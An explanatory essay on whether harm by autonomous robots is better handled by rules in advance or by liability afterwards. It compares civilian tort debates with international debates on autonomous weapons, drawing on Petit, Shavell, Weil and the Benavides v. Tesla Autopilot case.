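# Rules in Advance or Liability Afterwards for Harm by Autonomous Robots: Why the Domestic and International Debates Differ

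## What are the two debates about harm by robots?

An autonomous robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Governments and courts have two main tools for dealing with actual or possible harm by such machines. Ex ante regulation means rules that a robot or its user must meet before sale or use, such as permits, safety standards or bans. Ex post liability means a legal duty to pay or otherwise answer for harm after it has happened. Lawyers who write about civilian robots mostly debate liability, while diplomats who discuss robotic weapons mostly debate rules in advance, including a complete ban. In a 2016 lecture, law professor Nicolas Petit compared the two debates and tentatively suggested why they differ.

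In *Make Room for Robots*, Moe and Andrews (2026) stress that robots vary in function, size, autonomy and the spaces they occupy. They mention a security robot in a corporate lobby, a police robot in a subway station and a delivery robot on a Chicago pavement that made pedestrians step out of its way. For the law of harm, it matters mainly that these machines can "act upon the world", an idea that lawyers often take from the law professor Ryan Calo.

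### A cat and a petrol station

Petit and De Cooman (2020), in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, imagine a robot gardener whose visual recognition module malfunctions, so that it mistakes the neighbour's cat for a parasite and sprays it with toxic pesticide. The neighbour will want to know whether the robot's owner, its maker, or perhaps the firm that wrote the recognition software must pay. A court would face much the same question if a careless human gardener had sprayed the cat. Petit and De Cooman discuss a similar case, in which a robot causes damage while mowing a lawn, and ask whether legislatures need special rules on robot gardeners. Their answer is "a sure no".

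In the other case, a real one, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* reported in August, in Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), that no human had been steering. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report, lists the reasons Ukrainian investigators gave. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted any radio signal. The drones contained small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each and stored images of the terrain to keep the aircraft on course. The investigators also found code that they said showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. According to their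 reconstruction, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the drone then chooses what to hit there, for example a propane tank.

This account comes from one side in a war, and the newspaper's report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three, although its reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two others. But it is hard to see how anyone could have steered a drone that has no antenna and sends no signal. On the investigators' account, it was an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. A person chose the petrol station beforehand, but nobody chose the final target.

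The families in Zaporizhzhia have at least as strong a claim to compensation as the cat's owner, but compensation was not what people discussed after the strike. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites experts who believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, and analysts who saw a dangerous threshold crossed. That worry is more about future strikes than about this one, and it raises the question of whether armies should use such machines at all, and if so under what limits. Hardly anyone would ask the same about robot gardeners because of one poisoned cat.

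### The legal terms

Unless a legislature has passed a special law on garden robots, the general law of tort (civil wrongs), contract and product liability governs the case of the cat. These default legal rules apply to any new technology that has no special law, and they give a claimant several ways to bring a claim.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The robot's owner might be negligent if they sent it out again the morning after it sprayed a hedgehog. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone was careless, so the owner's precautions would be no defence. Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product, and a recognition module that cannot tell a cat from a parasite is an obvious candidate for a defect. Immunity is legal protection that blocks a lawsuit whatever its merits, so the cat's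 owner would lose even with perfect evidence.

Robots do put some strain on these rules. The economic analysis of tort law, which studies how the prospect of paying damages changes people's behaviour, traditionally assumes at least two human actors, an injurer and a victim. The 2021 article *Liability for robots I* calls this assumption increasingly tenuous as automated technology advances. With the garden robot, it is not obvious which human, if any, was the injurer.

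The drone falls under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and includes the protection of civilians. IHL bound Russia and Ukraine before anyone built an autonomous drone, so the military debate also starts from existing law. Robots raise puzzles under existing international law too. Calo wonders whether an autonomous submarine over which the United States keeps too little control would still count as a "vessel" entitled to pass through Chinese waters.

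The main forum for new rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, without a mandate for a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

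### Petit's comparison

One of the slides Petit uploaded from his 2016 lecture, headed "Liability v warfare", contrasts the two debates on four points.

| | Civilian robots | Robots in war |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the technology | Hardly questioned | Contested |
| What the dispute is about | Immunity for makers | A ban |
| Legal starting point | Existing law | New rules in advance |
| Level of discussion | National | International |

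The rows of the table are connected, as the best-known proposal for immunity shows. Petit and De Cooman report that Calo proposed protecting makers and distributors of open robots, which customers can adapt to their own purposes, from lawsuits over what those customers do with them. Makers would stay liable under ordinary product safety law. American law already protects gun makers and website operators in a similar way. Calo worried that uncertain liability would scare off investors, or push firms towards robots that do one narrow task and carry little legal risk. That argument appeals only to someone who already thinks that more robots, and more versatile ones, would be a good thing, so it depends on the first row.

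The campaign against autonomous weapons starts from the opposite judgement. In July 2015, a year before Petit's lecture, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter in which they described a military AI arms race as "a bad idea" and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The campaigners dispute the value of the technology itself, so it would make little sense to discuss immunity for its makers with them. Liability comes up later, if at all.

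The third row, on the legal starting point, matches a distinction that Petit and De Cooman draw between ways of thinking about AI and law. In what they call the black letter model, a lawyer applies existing statutes and case law to a set of facts, usually a dispute that has already arisen, as the lawyer for the cat's owner does. In the risk regulation model, regulators try to make harm less likely or less severe before it occurs. When scientists cannot estimate the probability of harm and the consequences would be unbearable, the model's adherents fall back on the precautionary principle, a duty to do everything possible to avoid catastrophe even without firm evidence that it is coming. Petit and De Cooman trace the calls for bans on lethal autonomous weapons to this principle.

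As for the last row, tort and product liability are mostly matters for national courts and legislatures, and a lawsuit between neighbours rarely involves another country. A state gains little from giving up a weapon that its rivals keep, which is one reason to negotiate a ban between states.

### Three kinds of externality

Petit suggested that the debates differ "possibly because" civilian robots produce discrete externalities, whereas robots in war raise systemic and existential ones. In *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (2017), he considered whether a social planner should adopt special rules for robots or leave matters to the courts and ordinary property, contract and liability law. He proposed a general method in which the answer depends on the type of externality. He defined these types more fully in his 2020 paper with Jerome De Cooman, a legal scholar at the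 University of Liège.

In ordinary economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that an activity brings to people who have no part in it. Petit and De Cooman use the word more widely, counting everyone other than the AI system itself as a third party, which seems to include even the robot's owner. People overinvest in activities with negative externalities and underinvest in those with positive ones, which gives a government a reason to step in with taxes, subsidies or rules.

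Discrete externalities are personal, random, rare or endurable, but need not be all four. Personal ones fall on individuals, random ones could strike anybody with equal chance, and endurable ones do not drastically change the quality of life of those who bear them. The poisoned cat is the standard example, but Petit and De Cooman also include an industrial robot that restarts abruptly and kills a worker. Since the class can include a death, it has more to do with how far the harm spreads through society than with how bad it is for the victim.

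Systemic externalities are local, predictable, frequent or unsustainable, though again one effect need not have every property. "Local" is a slightly misleading label, since it means that the effect reaches a non-trivial segment of the population. "Unsustainable" means that the effect lastingly changes that group's well-being. The main examples are machines replacing factory workers and a general loss of privacy as AI systems gather more information. Automation may also have positive effects of this kind, such as new jobs and lower prices.

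Existential externalities, which Petit and De Cooman call "existernalities", are global, improbable, unpredictable and terminal. An effect must have all four properties to qualify, although they note in a footnote that an imminent threat may be predictable. Improbable effects are those that sensible people usually dismiss as fiction, and terminal ones could extinguish humanity as we know it. The class also includes acts that would destroy the philosophical and ethical foundations of a society. Their examples of negative existernalities include lethal autonomous weapons, human extinction and malign superintelligence. The harm they have in mind from such weapons is a permanent state of war, which is very different from an incident that kills three people at a petrol station.

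They concede that the classification is imperfect. Suppose a self-driving car malfunctions and seriously injures a bystander. The accident seems discrete because it is personal, random and rare, but it also reveals a safety defect in the technology, which worries people far beyond the victim's family. It is not systemic either, because it is neither frequent nor widespread. They place the case somewhere between the two classes.

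### A legal response for each

Petit and De Cooman would leave discrete externalities entirely to existing law. Courts would settle disputes one at a time, after the event, under the general rules of property, contract and liability. Petit and De Cooman find this acceptable because such harms cannot significantly affect society, and efficient because different courts can try different solutions and learn from one another.

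Systemic externalities require public policy, but it should be made cautiously. A regulator who acts early knows too little about the technology, and one who waits may find it too entrenched to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The suggested solution is to try rules on a small scale and weigh their costs and benefits before and after the trial. Japan has done something similar with its "Tokku" zones, where robot makers may test their machines on public roads. Even in Petit and De Cooman's scheme, the dispute over immunity is about more than individual accidents. They list immunity among the questions that positive systemic externalities raise, because shielding makers from liability might encourage technology that benefits a whole society.

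For existential externalities, Petit and De Cooman accept regulation in advance, even without any prior experiment or harm. They argue that banning something harmless does some harm, but people survive to correct the error, whereas nobody can undo a failure to stop a truly existential threat. In their view, this excuses any number of unnecessary bans. Because the threat is global, they think international organisations should in principle decide, but they expect gridlock there and mention the "endless discussions" at the United Nations over autonomous weapons. They suggest that regional bodies such as the European Union might make a better start.

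The scheme reproduces much of the table on the 2016 slide. If civilian robots cause only discrete harms, one would expect lawyers to begin with existing law and national courts. If robotic weapons threaten whole populations or humanity, one would expect diplomats to seek international rules in advance.

Petit writes "possibly because", so this is a hypothesis, which later sections test. It combines a claim about the harms civilian robots cause, a claim about the harms autonomous weapons cause, and a claim that this difference made the debates diverge. The third claim does not follow from the first two, because diplomats could want a ban for some other reason even if autonomous weapons threaten humanity. The 2020 scheme concerns how societies ought to respond to each kind of harm, whereas the slide offers a reason why lawyers and diplomats in fact argue as they do.

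## When does liability after an accident work, and when are rules in advance needed?

Petit and De Cooman choose between courts and advance rules based on how far a harm spreads through society. Economists who study accident law ask which tool would lead whoever creates the risk to take a sensible amount of care. They also consider the size of the possible harm, but mainly in relation to what the injurer owns and how likely the victims are to sue.

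### How damages make a maker careful

Suppose a firm has built a large warehouse robot that could cause an accident costing $10 million. The chance of that accident is 1% a year, and a sensor costing $40,000 a year would cut it to 0.1%. The sensor would reduce the expected harm from $100,000 a year (1% of $10 million) to $10,000. It is worth having because it prevents $90,000 of expected harm a year for $40,000.

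If the firm expects to pay for any accident in full, the sensor saves it $90,000 a year in expected damages. It will then buy the sensor out of self-interest, even if it doesn't care about the people in the warehouse. The government doesn't need to know that such a sensor exists.

*Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, contains the general version of this argument. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and x* is the level of care that minimizes it. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for care and pays h after every accident, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h and it chooses x*. Under negligence, the injurer pays h only if its care fell below a standard that the court sets. If the court sets the standard at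 x*, the injurer again spends x*, because spending less would make it liable for h after an accident and spending more would gain it nothing.

So both rules produce the right amount of care in theory, but negligence is harder for a court to apply. Under strict liability a judge only has to measure the harm, whereas under negligence the judge must also work out what the firm did and what it should have done. Negligence also leaves victims with some of the cost, because a firm that fits the sensor has taken due care and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. The price of the robot then leaves out the remaining $10,000 a year in harm, so robots sell for less than their full cost and firms will make too many of them.

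Liability matters more when the victims are strangers to the firm than when they are its customers. As Shavell points out, customers who know how dangerous a product is will pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to make it safer even without lawsuits. A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot is not a customer, so only the law can make the manufacturer take that injury into account.

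### Shavell's four factors

The argument so far assumes that the maker expects to pay in full every time its robot causes harm. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Shavell asked when that assumption fails and whether a regulator would do better. He identified four factors: whether the injurer can pay, whether it might escape suit, whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, and what each system costs to run.

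The case for rules in advance is stronger when a maker is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award. A maker with only $2 million in assets loses at most $2 million, even if the accident causes $10 million in harm. The $40,000 sensor lowers its expected payments by only $18,000, so the maker will not buy it. A rule requiring the sensor before sale avoids this problem because it applies to all makers, whatever their assets.

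The chance of escaping suit points the same way. If only 30% of victims sue, the sensor saves even a wealthy maker just $27,000.

| Maker's situation | Expected payments without sensor | Expected payments with sensor | Saving | Buys the $40,000 sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every claim in full | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Has only $2 million | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | No |
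| Faces suit 30% of the time | $30,000 | $3,000 | $27,000 | No |

The two problems can also combine. A maker with $6 million would buy the sensor if victims always sued, and a rich maker would buy it if they sued 60% of the time. But a maker with $6 million and a 60% chance of being sued would save only $32,400 by buying the sensor, so it would not buy it.

In Shavell's examples, victims might not sue because the harm is hard to trace to its source, appears many years later or is spread so thinly that a lawsuit is not worth each person's trouble. One such harm is lung cancer that might or might not come from someone's workplace. A robot that runs into somebody is much easier to identify, although the victim may still struggle to show whose mistake caused the collision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with general-purpose AI systems. Harms are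 hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread among developers, application builders, deployers and users.

People who create a risk usually know more about it than officials do, which favours liability. Shavell's example is a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits the neighbour's garage. The man can look at the tree and the garage, but no public authority could know much about them. Robot makers likewise tend to know more than officials do about their own machines and where customers use them.

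A regulator who lacks this knowledge will make mistakes. Suppose it requires the $40,000 sensor on every warehouse robot, including a small one whose worst accident would cost $1 million. The sensor prevents only $9,000 of expected harm a year on that robot, so the rule wastes $31,000. With these probabilities, the sensor is worth its price only if an accident would cost more than about $4.4 million. The regulator could exempt the less dangerous robots, but it would first have to find out which ones they are.

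Sometimes, though, the authorities know as much about a risk as private parties do, or more. Everybody knows that driving fast through a school zone is dangerous, and it may take an epidemiologist to recognise a carcinogen. Shavell thinks regulation is more attractive in such cases. A robot maker might know less than a public agency if its own record contains no accidents and the agency has collected reports from the whole industry.

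The last factor, administrative cost, also tends to favour liability. Courts and lawyers cost money only after somebody gets hurt, whereas a regulator must inspect robots that will never hurt anyone. The saving is greatest when accidents are rare. But lawsuits can be an expensive way to deal with pollution that affects millions of people, and they don't always make people more careful. In his 2005 survey, Shavell noted that about half of American tort litigation concerned car accidents. He suspected that much of it might be wasteful, since drivers already fear injury and criminal charges.

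Shavell thought that the law roughly matched his theory, with ordinary accidents left mainly to the courts and large health and environmental hazards regulated directly. He admitted that the match was loose and that interest groups also shape the law. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer doubt that firms' inability to pay damages explains all regulation, because many regulated firms are large and able to pay. They argue that courts and regulators both make mistakes, and that fear of a mistaken judgment can deter firms from activities that would benefit society. Clear safety standards may then encourage those activities, and it can even make sense to bar lawsuits against firms that comply. This argument bears on the dispute over immunity for robot makers, for which economists have also built liability models specific to robots.

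### Monitoring conduct, monitoring results, or both

In a 1977 article that Shavell lists in his survey, the economist Donald Wittman compared prior regulation with liability by what the authorities have to observe. Prior regulation monitors inputs, meaning what people do, and liability monitors outputs, meaning the harm that results. The better choice depends largely on which is cheaper to observe. An inspector can check in a minute whether a robot has the required sensor. Checking whether its operator pays attention on a quiet night shift is much harder, so it may be easier to wait for an accident and measure the damage. Liability then gives the operator a reason to be careful in ways that no inspector could see.

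A legislature can use both rules in advance and liability after an accident. American drug makers, for example, must test new medicines before sale and may still face product liability suits afterwards. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell showed why using both can be better than using either alone. A safety standard sets a minimum for firms that liability would barely deter, while the threat of a lawsuit leads more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires.

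He illustrated this with imaginary firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator relied on a single standard without liability, the best one would require each firm to spend $86.12 on care. That is the right amount for a firm that could cause $55,000 of harm, but too much for safer firms and too little for more dangerous ones. If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit, it is best to combine liability with a lower standard of $70. Firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm then spend only the minimum, and the others choose to spend more. But if firms have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of facing suit, liability is too weak to add anything, and the best standard is again $86.12.

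Shavell's case for using both rules and liability depends on firms that cannot pay or do not expect to be sued. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason that applies even to rich firms that always face suit. Under negligence, a firm must guess how much care a court will demand, and finds out only after the accident.

The firm's guess about how a court would rule can determine whether it buys the $40,000 sensor. Suppose it thinks a court would find it negligent 35% of the time without the sensor and 20% of the time with it. Its expected damages are $35,000 without the sensor and $2,000 with it. Buying the sensor would bring its total expected cost to $42,000, so the firm doesn't buy it, even though the sensor would prevent $90,000 of expected harm.

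Uncertainty can also make firms too careful. Suppose a firm already has the sensor, and a backup costing another $6,000 a year would cut the accident risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. The backup costs more than the $5,000 of expected harm it prevents each year. But if it also lowers the chance of a finding of negligence from 80% to 10%, the firm's expected damages fall from $8,000 to $500, so the firm buys it.

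In the working-paper version, Kolstad and colleagues proved that firms take too little care if uncertainty about the legal standard is large enough and too much if it is small enough. They gave genetic engineering as an example of a very uncertain standard and car accidents as an example of a settled one. Autonomous robots are probably closer to genetic engineering in 1987, since judges have had few chances to decide how much care a robot maker must take.

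A safety rule helps where firms take too little care, but makes matters worse where they already take too much, because it always pushes care upwards. The best rule requires less care than would be ideal. Once the law sets a minimum, firms know that no court will accept less, so they expect courts to demand more on average and take more care than the minimum. A minimum set at the ideal level would therefore lead them to take too much care. A lower minimum works only because compliance is not a complete defence in court. If it were, firms would have no reason to do more than the rule requires, and the regulator alone would have to get the level right.

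Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, showed that the proof needs a mild extra premise, which they supplied. Kolstad and colleagues also left out bankruptcy and administrative costs, and they assumed that regulators enforce the rule perfectly.

Injury and death are a further reason to use both tools, since money cannot fully make up for them. Shavell notes that damages for a death often depend on lost earnings, which makes them low for children and the elderly. A robot maker that counts only its expected damages would therefore spend too little on protecting a playground or a care home. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* models this problem for cases where potential victims can also affect their own exposure to risk. When compensation is only partial, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with rules in advance.

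### Harms that nobody could pay for

The judgment-proof maker discussed so far is a small firm that could not pay for all the harm its large robot might cause. In his survey, Shavell describes several remedies short of a detailed safety rule. A court could hold a richer party, such as the warehouse owner, liable for accidents caused by the small maker's robots, and the owner would then insist on the sensor. The state could require makers to hold a minimum level of assets, although this would also exclude some poor firms whose products are worth having.

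Or the state could require insurance. Suppose the maker with $2 million must buy cover for the full $10 million. An insurer that can check for the sensor would charge roughly $10,000 a year if the robot has it and $100,000 if it does not, so the maker would fit it. An insurer that cannot check would charge the same either way, and the maker would have even less reason to be careful, because the insurer now pays for the accident. Evidence from practice is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concludes that insurers have most to contribute where accidents would be catastrophic and the victims are not the firm's own customers. He expects that policymakers will have to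 intervene before insurers play this role in the frontier AI industry.

Insurers also have limited funds. The United States addressed this problem in civilian nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The paper credits the Act with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market while keeping the power companies accountable. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) is more critical of the incentives, because the government based its fees on each plant's maximum power output. An operator could therefore lower its fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running a safer one.

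Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm far greater than it could pay for, and beyond some point even a government could not compensate the victims. In a Noema essay, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be two million instead. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $2 million a year to remove the danger entirely.

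Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, believes that the same problem could undermine tort law if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend. He thinks the task would then be to find efficient safety regulation to apply in advance. He also opposes giving AI systems legal personality. A robot with legal personality would usually have no money, so suing it would do little good.

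### Weil's punitive damages

Weil thinks that liability can do more than Kovac allows. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he builds on an older use of punitive damages, which are damages above the harm done. If a maker is sued only 30% of the time, a court can restore its incentive to be careful by multiplying the damages. For a $10 million accident, the court would award about $33 million, so that the maker expects to pay $10 million on average. Weil extends this to injurers who escape paying because the harm is too large. No court could collect after such a catastrophe, so he thinks courts should charge for the risk earlier, when a related but smaller accident happens.

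Suppose that each year a fault in a robot's control software has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of disabling robots everywhere at once, at a cost of $100 billion, which nobody could pay. The expected harm is $10,000 a year from the small accident and $1 million a year from the large one. To make the firm bear the expected cost of both, a court would award $101 million after the small accident, consisting of $1 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. The firm would then expect to pay 1% of $101 million, or $1.01 million a year, which equals the total expected harm. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil states the general aim that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

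The weak point is the 1 in 100,000 risk, which no court could observe. A jury that thought it was 1 in 10,000 would award about ten times as much. Trout doubts that courts could do better than erratic guesses. He also thinks that small accidents that reliably indicate the large risk may be hard to find, and that the proposal may violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. Even if courts could do the calculation, the signal to developers would be so indirect that they might think it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on good engineers.

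Firms might also prevent the warning accidents while leaving the catastrophe as likely as before. Weil accepted this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together, so that a firm gains most from precautions that reduce both. That is reasonable in principle, but the court would have to estimate another number that nobody has measured.

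Some catastrophes may give no warning, and Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble dealing with that risk. He adds that if one lab's conduct spurs the leading labs to move faster and take less care, liability cannot make the first lab pay for the resulting harm.

Trout's alternative is a compulsory government scheme that collects money before any accident by charging AI developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would be based on a survey of experts, including the developers. A payment formula would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, which under certain conditions makes honesty the best strategy. Developers would still be tempted to understate the risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The fee resembles a tax on risk, and Shavell explains why such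 a tax can work on a poor firm. If pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm, a firm with $100,000 cannot pay for the harm but can easily pay $10,000 for the risk. Trout's scheme does not require waiting for a suitable small accident, but someone must still know roughly how likely the catastrophe is.

The disagreement is partly about which tool should come first. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) disputes the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that tort law should serve mainly as a stopgap until there is regulation. But Weil's programme, as described in Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a February talk, includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A duty to insure before operating is itself a rule in advance. Weil probably needs it, because a firm that cannot pay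 $101 million after the small accident is no better deterred than before.

### Acting too early or too late

A legislature that decides it needs rules must still decide when to write them, and it risks acting either in ignorance or too late. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A rule written for the first warehouse robots might require a sensor that engineers would otherwise soon replace with a better one. Twenty years later the regulator may know which sensor to require, but warehouses will be full of robots that can't be fitted with it. Trout calls modern AI a classic case of this dilemma.

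A judge who decides liability after an accident does not have to predict which accidents will happen. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues on similar grounds for relying more on liability for AI. The systems adapt and behave differently in different settings, so even sophisticated advance rules cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in use. But the maker still has to predict what a court will demand, and Kolstad and colleagues showed that great uncertainty about this leads firms to take too little care. That uncertainty is likely to be greatest when the technology is new and regulators know least, so liability may be weakest then.

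With liability, the lessons also come from accidents. That may be tolerable when a robot damages some shelves, since the owner gets paid and other makers learn from the case, but it is a bad way to learn about harm that nobody could repair. Trout recommends giving his own scheme an expiry date, as American lawmakers did with the Price-Anderson Act and the federal terrorism insurance programme, so that the government has to reconsider it as knowledge improves. An expiry date makes it less harmful to act early and be wrong, but a rule can also lapse while the danger remains.

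## Who pays today when a civilian robot injures someone?

Liability makes a robot's maker careful only if injured people can win their cases and collect the money. Suppose a self-driving car turns a corner, hits a pedestrian crossing a side street and breaks her leg. She has hospital bills and cannot work for three months. She might recover money from whoever was using the car, the employer of someone paid to watch it, the car's maker or an insurer.

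Who pays depends largely on how much of the driving the car does, which the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades by level. A Level 2 car, such as a Tesla running Autopilot, steers and controls its own speed, but a human driver must watch the road. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no human attention within a defined area, and its driver's seat may be empty.

### The driver or operator

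To win in negligence, the pedestrian must prove that somebody's carelessness caused her injury. This is often easy against the driver of a Level 2 car, because the driver has to watch the road whatever the software is doing. The car's records may also help. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

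A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi would have to sue the company that operates it, because the passenger has done nothing careless. She would need to show that the company made a careless decision, such as sending out a car with a damaged sensor or running the service in thick fog. But the company holds the maintenance records and driving data, and the crash alone is not proof that anyone there was careless.

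*Liability for robots I* recounts how American courts handled a similar question with aircraft autopilots. They have mostly held the airline liable rather than the manufacturer, partly because pilots must monitor the autopilot and override it when flying becomes unsafe. That reasoning fits a Level 2 car fairly well, but it doesn't settle who is liable when a taxi has no driver. Some legislatures have left the question open. Tennessee's statute on automated vehicles refers courts to product liability law, common law and any other applicable law, which they would have applied without the statute.

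### The employer

An employer must pay for harm that its workers negligently cause while doing their jobs. An injured pedestrian would have to prove that a worker was careless and on duty, but not that the company did anything wrong. This rule helps when a car company pays somebody to supervise the car. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel, whose job was to watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks of her death.

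Autonomy weakens this claim because there may be no careless employee for the company to answer for. For example, one person in a control room may look after many cars and have reasonably trusted the one that hit the pedestrian. Software that makes a mistake is not an employee in law, even if it does much the same work as a driver.

In the United States, a warehouse worker hurt by a robot normally receives workers' compensation without having to prove fault, but it generally covers only medical costs and part of the lost wages. In return, the worker usually cannot sue the employer for more, though they can still sue the robot's maker.

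### The maker

Under product liability, the pedestrian does not have to show that anyone at the car company was careless, but she must prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury. American courts recognise three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a badly soldered camera. Software errors rarely count as manufacturing defects, because every car of the same model usually runs the same code. If that code makes the cars turn without checking for pedestrians, each car still matches its design.

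A design defect affects every unit of a model. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla in the case described below, sets out Florida's two tests for such defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, Florida courts judge the car by the technical knowledge that existed when it was made.

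The third kind, failure to warn, requires proof that the maker's inadequate warnings about a danger contributed to the accident. Such a claim makes more sense against the maker of a Level 2 car, whose driver might have heeded a better warning, than against the operator of a robotaxi.

Each of these claims becomes harder when software makes the driving decisions. The pedestrian needs an expert to explain why the car turned, but if a neural network made the decision, the expert may not be able to find a reason people can understand. The camera, the recognition software and the maps may come from three firms that blame one another. Learning or updates may also have changed how the car behaves since it was sold. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over what such a machine does to be held responsible for it.

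*Liability for robots I* describes another difficulty, which it calls design limitations. A self-driving car could not know, for example, that teenagers use a certain street for drag racing, and conventional product liability law does not treat leaving that fact out of the software as a design flaw. The car may injure someone there even though it worked as well as anyone could have expected.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

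The best-known American verdict concerns a Level 2 car. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

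The driver, McGee, was plainly careless. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes him telling the emergency services, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking". He also accepted that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's. He settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum, but the case did not end with him because the law can hold others liable besides the most obvious culprit.

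The claim against Tesla rested on other facts described in the same court order. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it didn't warn McGee about them or brake. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, to highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could turn it on elsewhere. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off because the driver isn't paying attention. He often got it back by shifting into park and then back into drive. On the last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

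Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out two of the four claims, manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. According to the defence law firm WSHB, the misrepresentation claim failed because the court found that Tesla owed the victims no direct duty of the kind that claim requires. The design defect and failure-to-warn claims went to the jury. Stempel (2025) reports that the warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

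Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the plaintiffs' two design theories, that Autopilot could be used on roads it could not handle and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee, the driver, might have been looking for his phone even in a car without Autopilot. The judge left the dispute to the jury.

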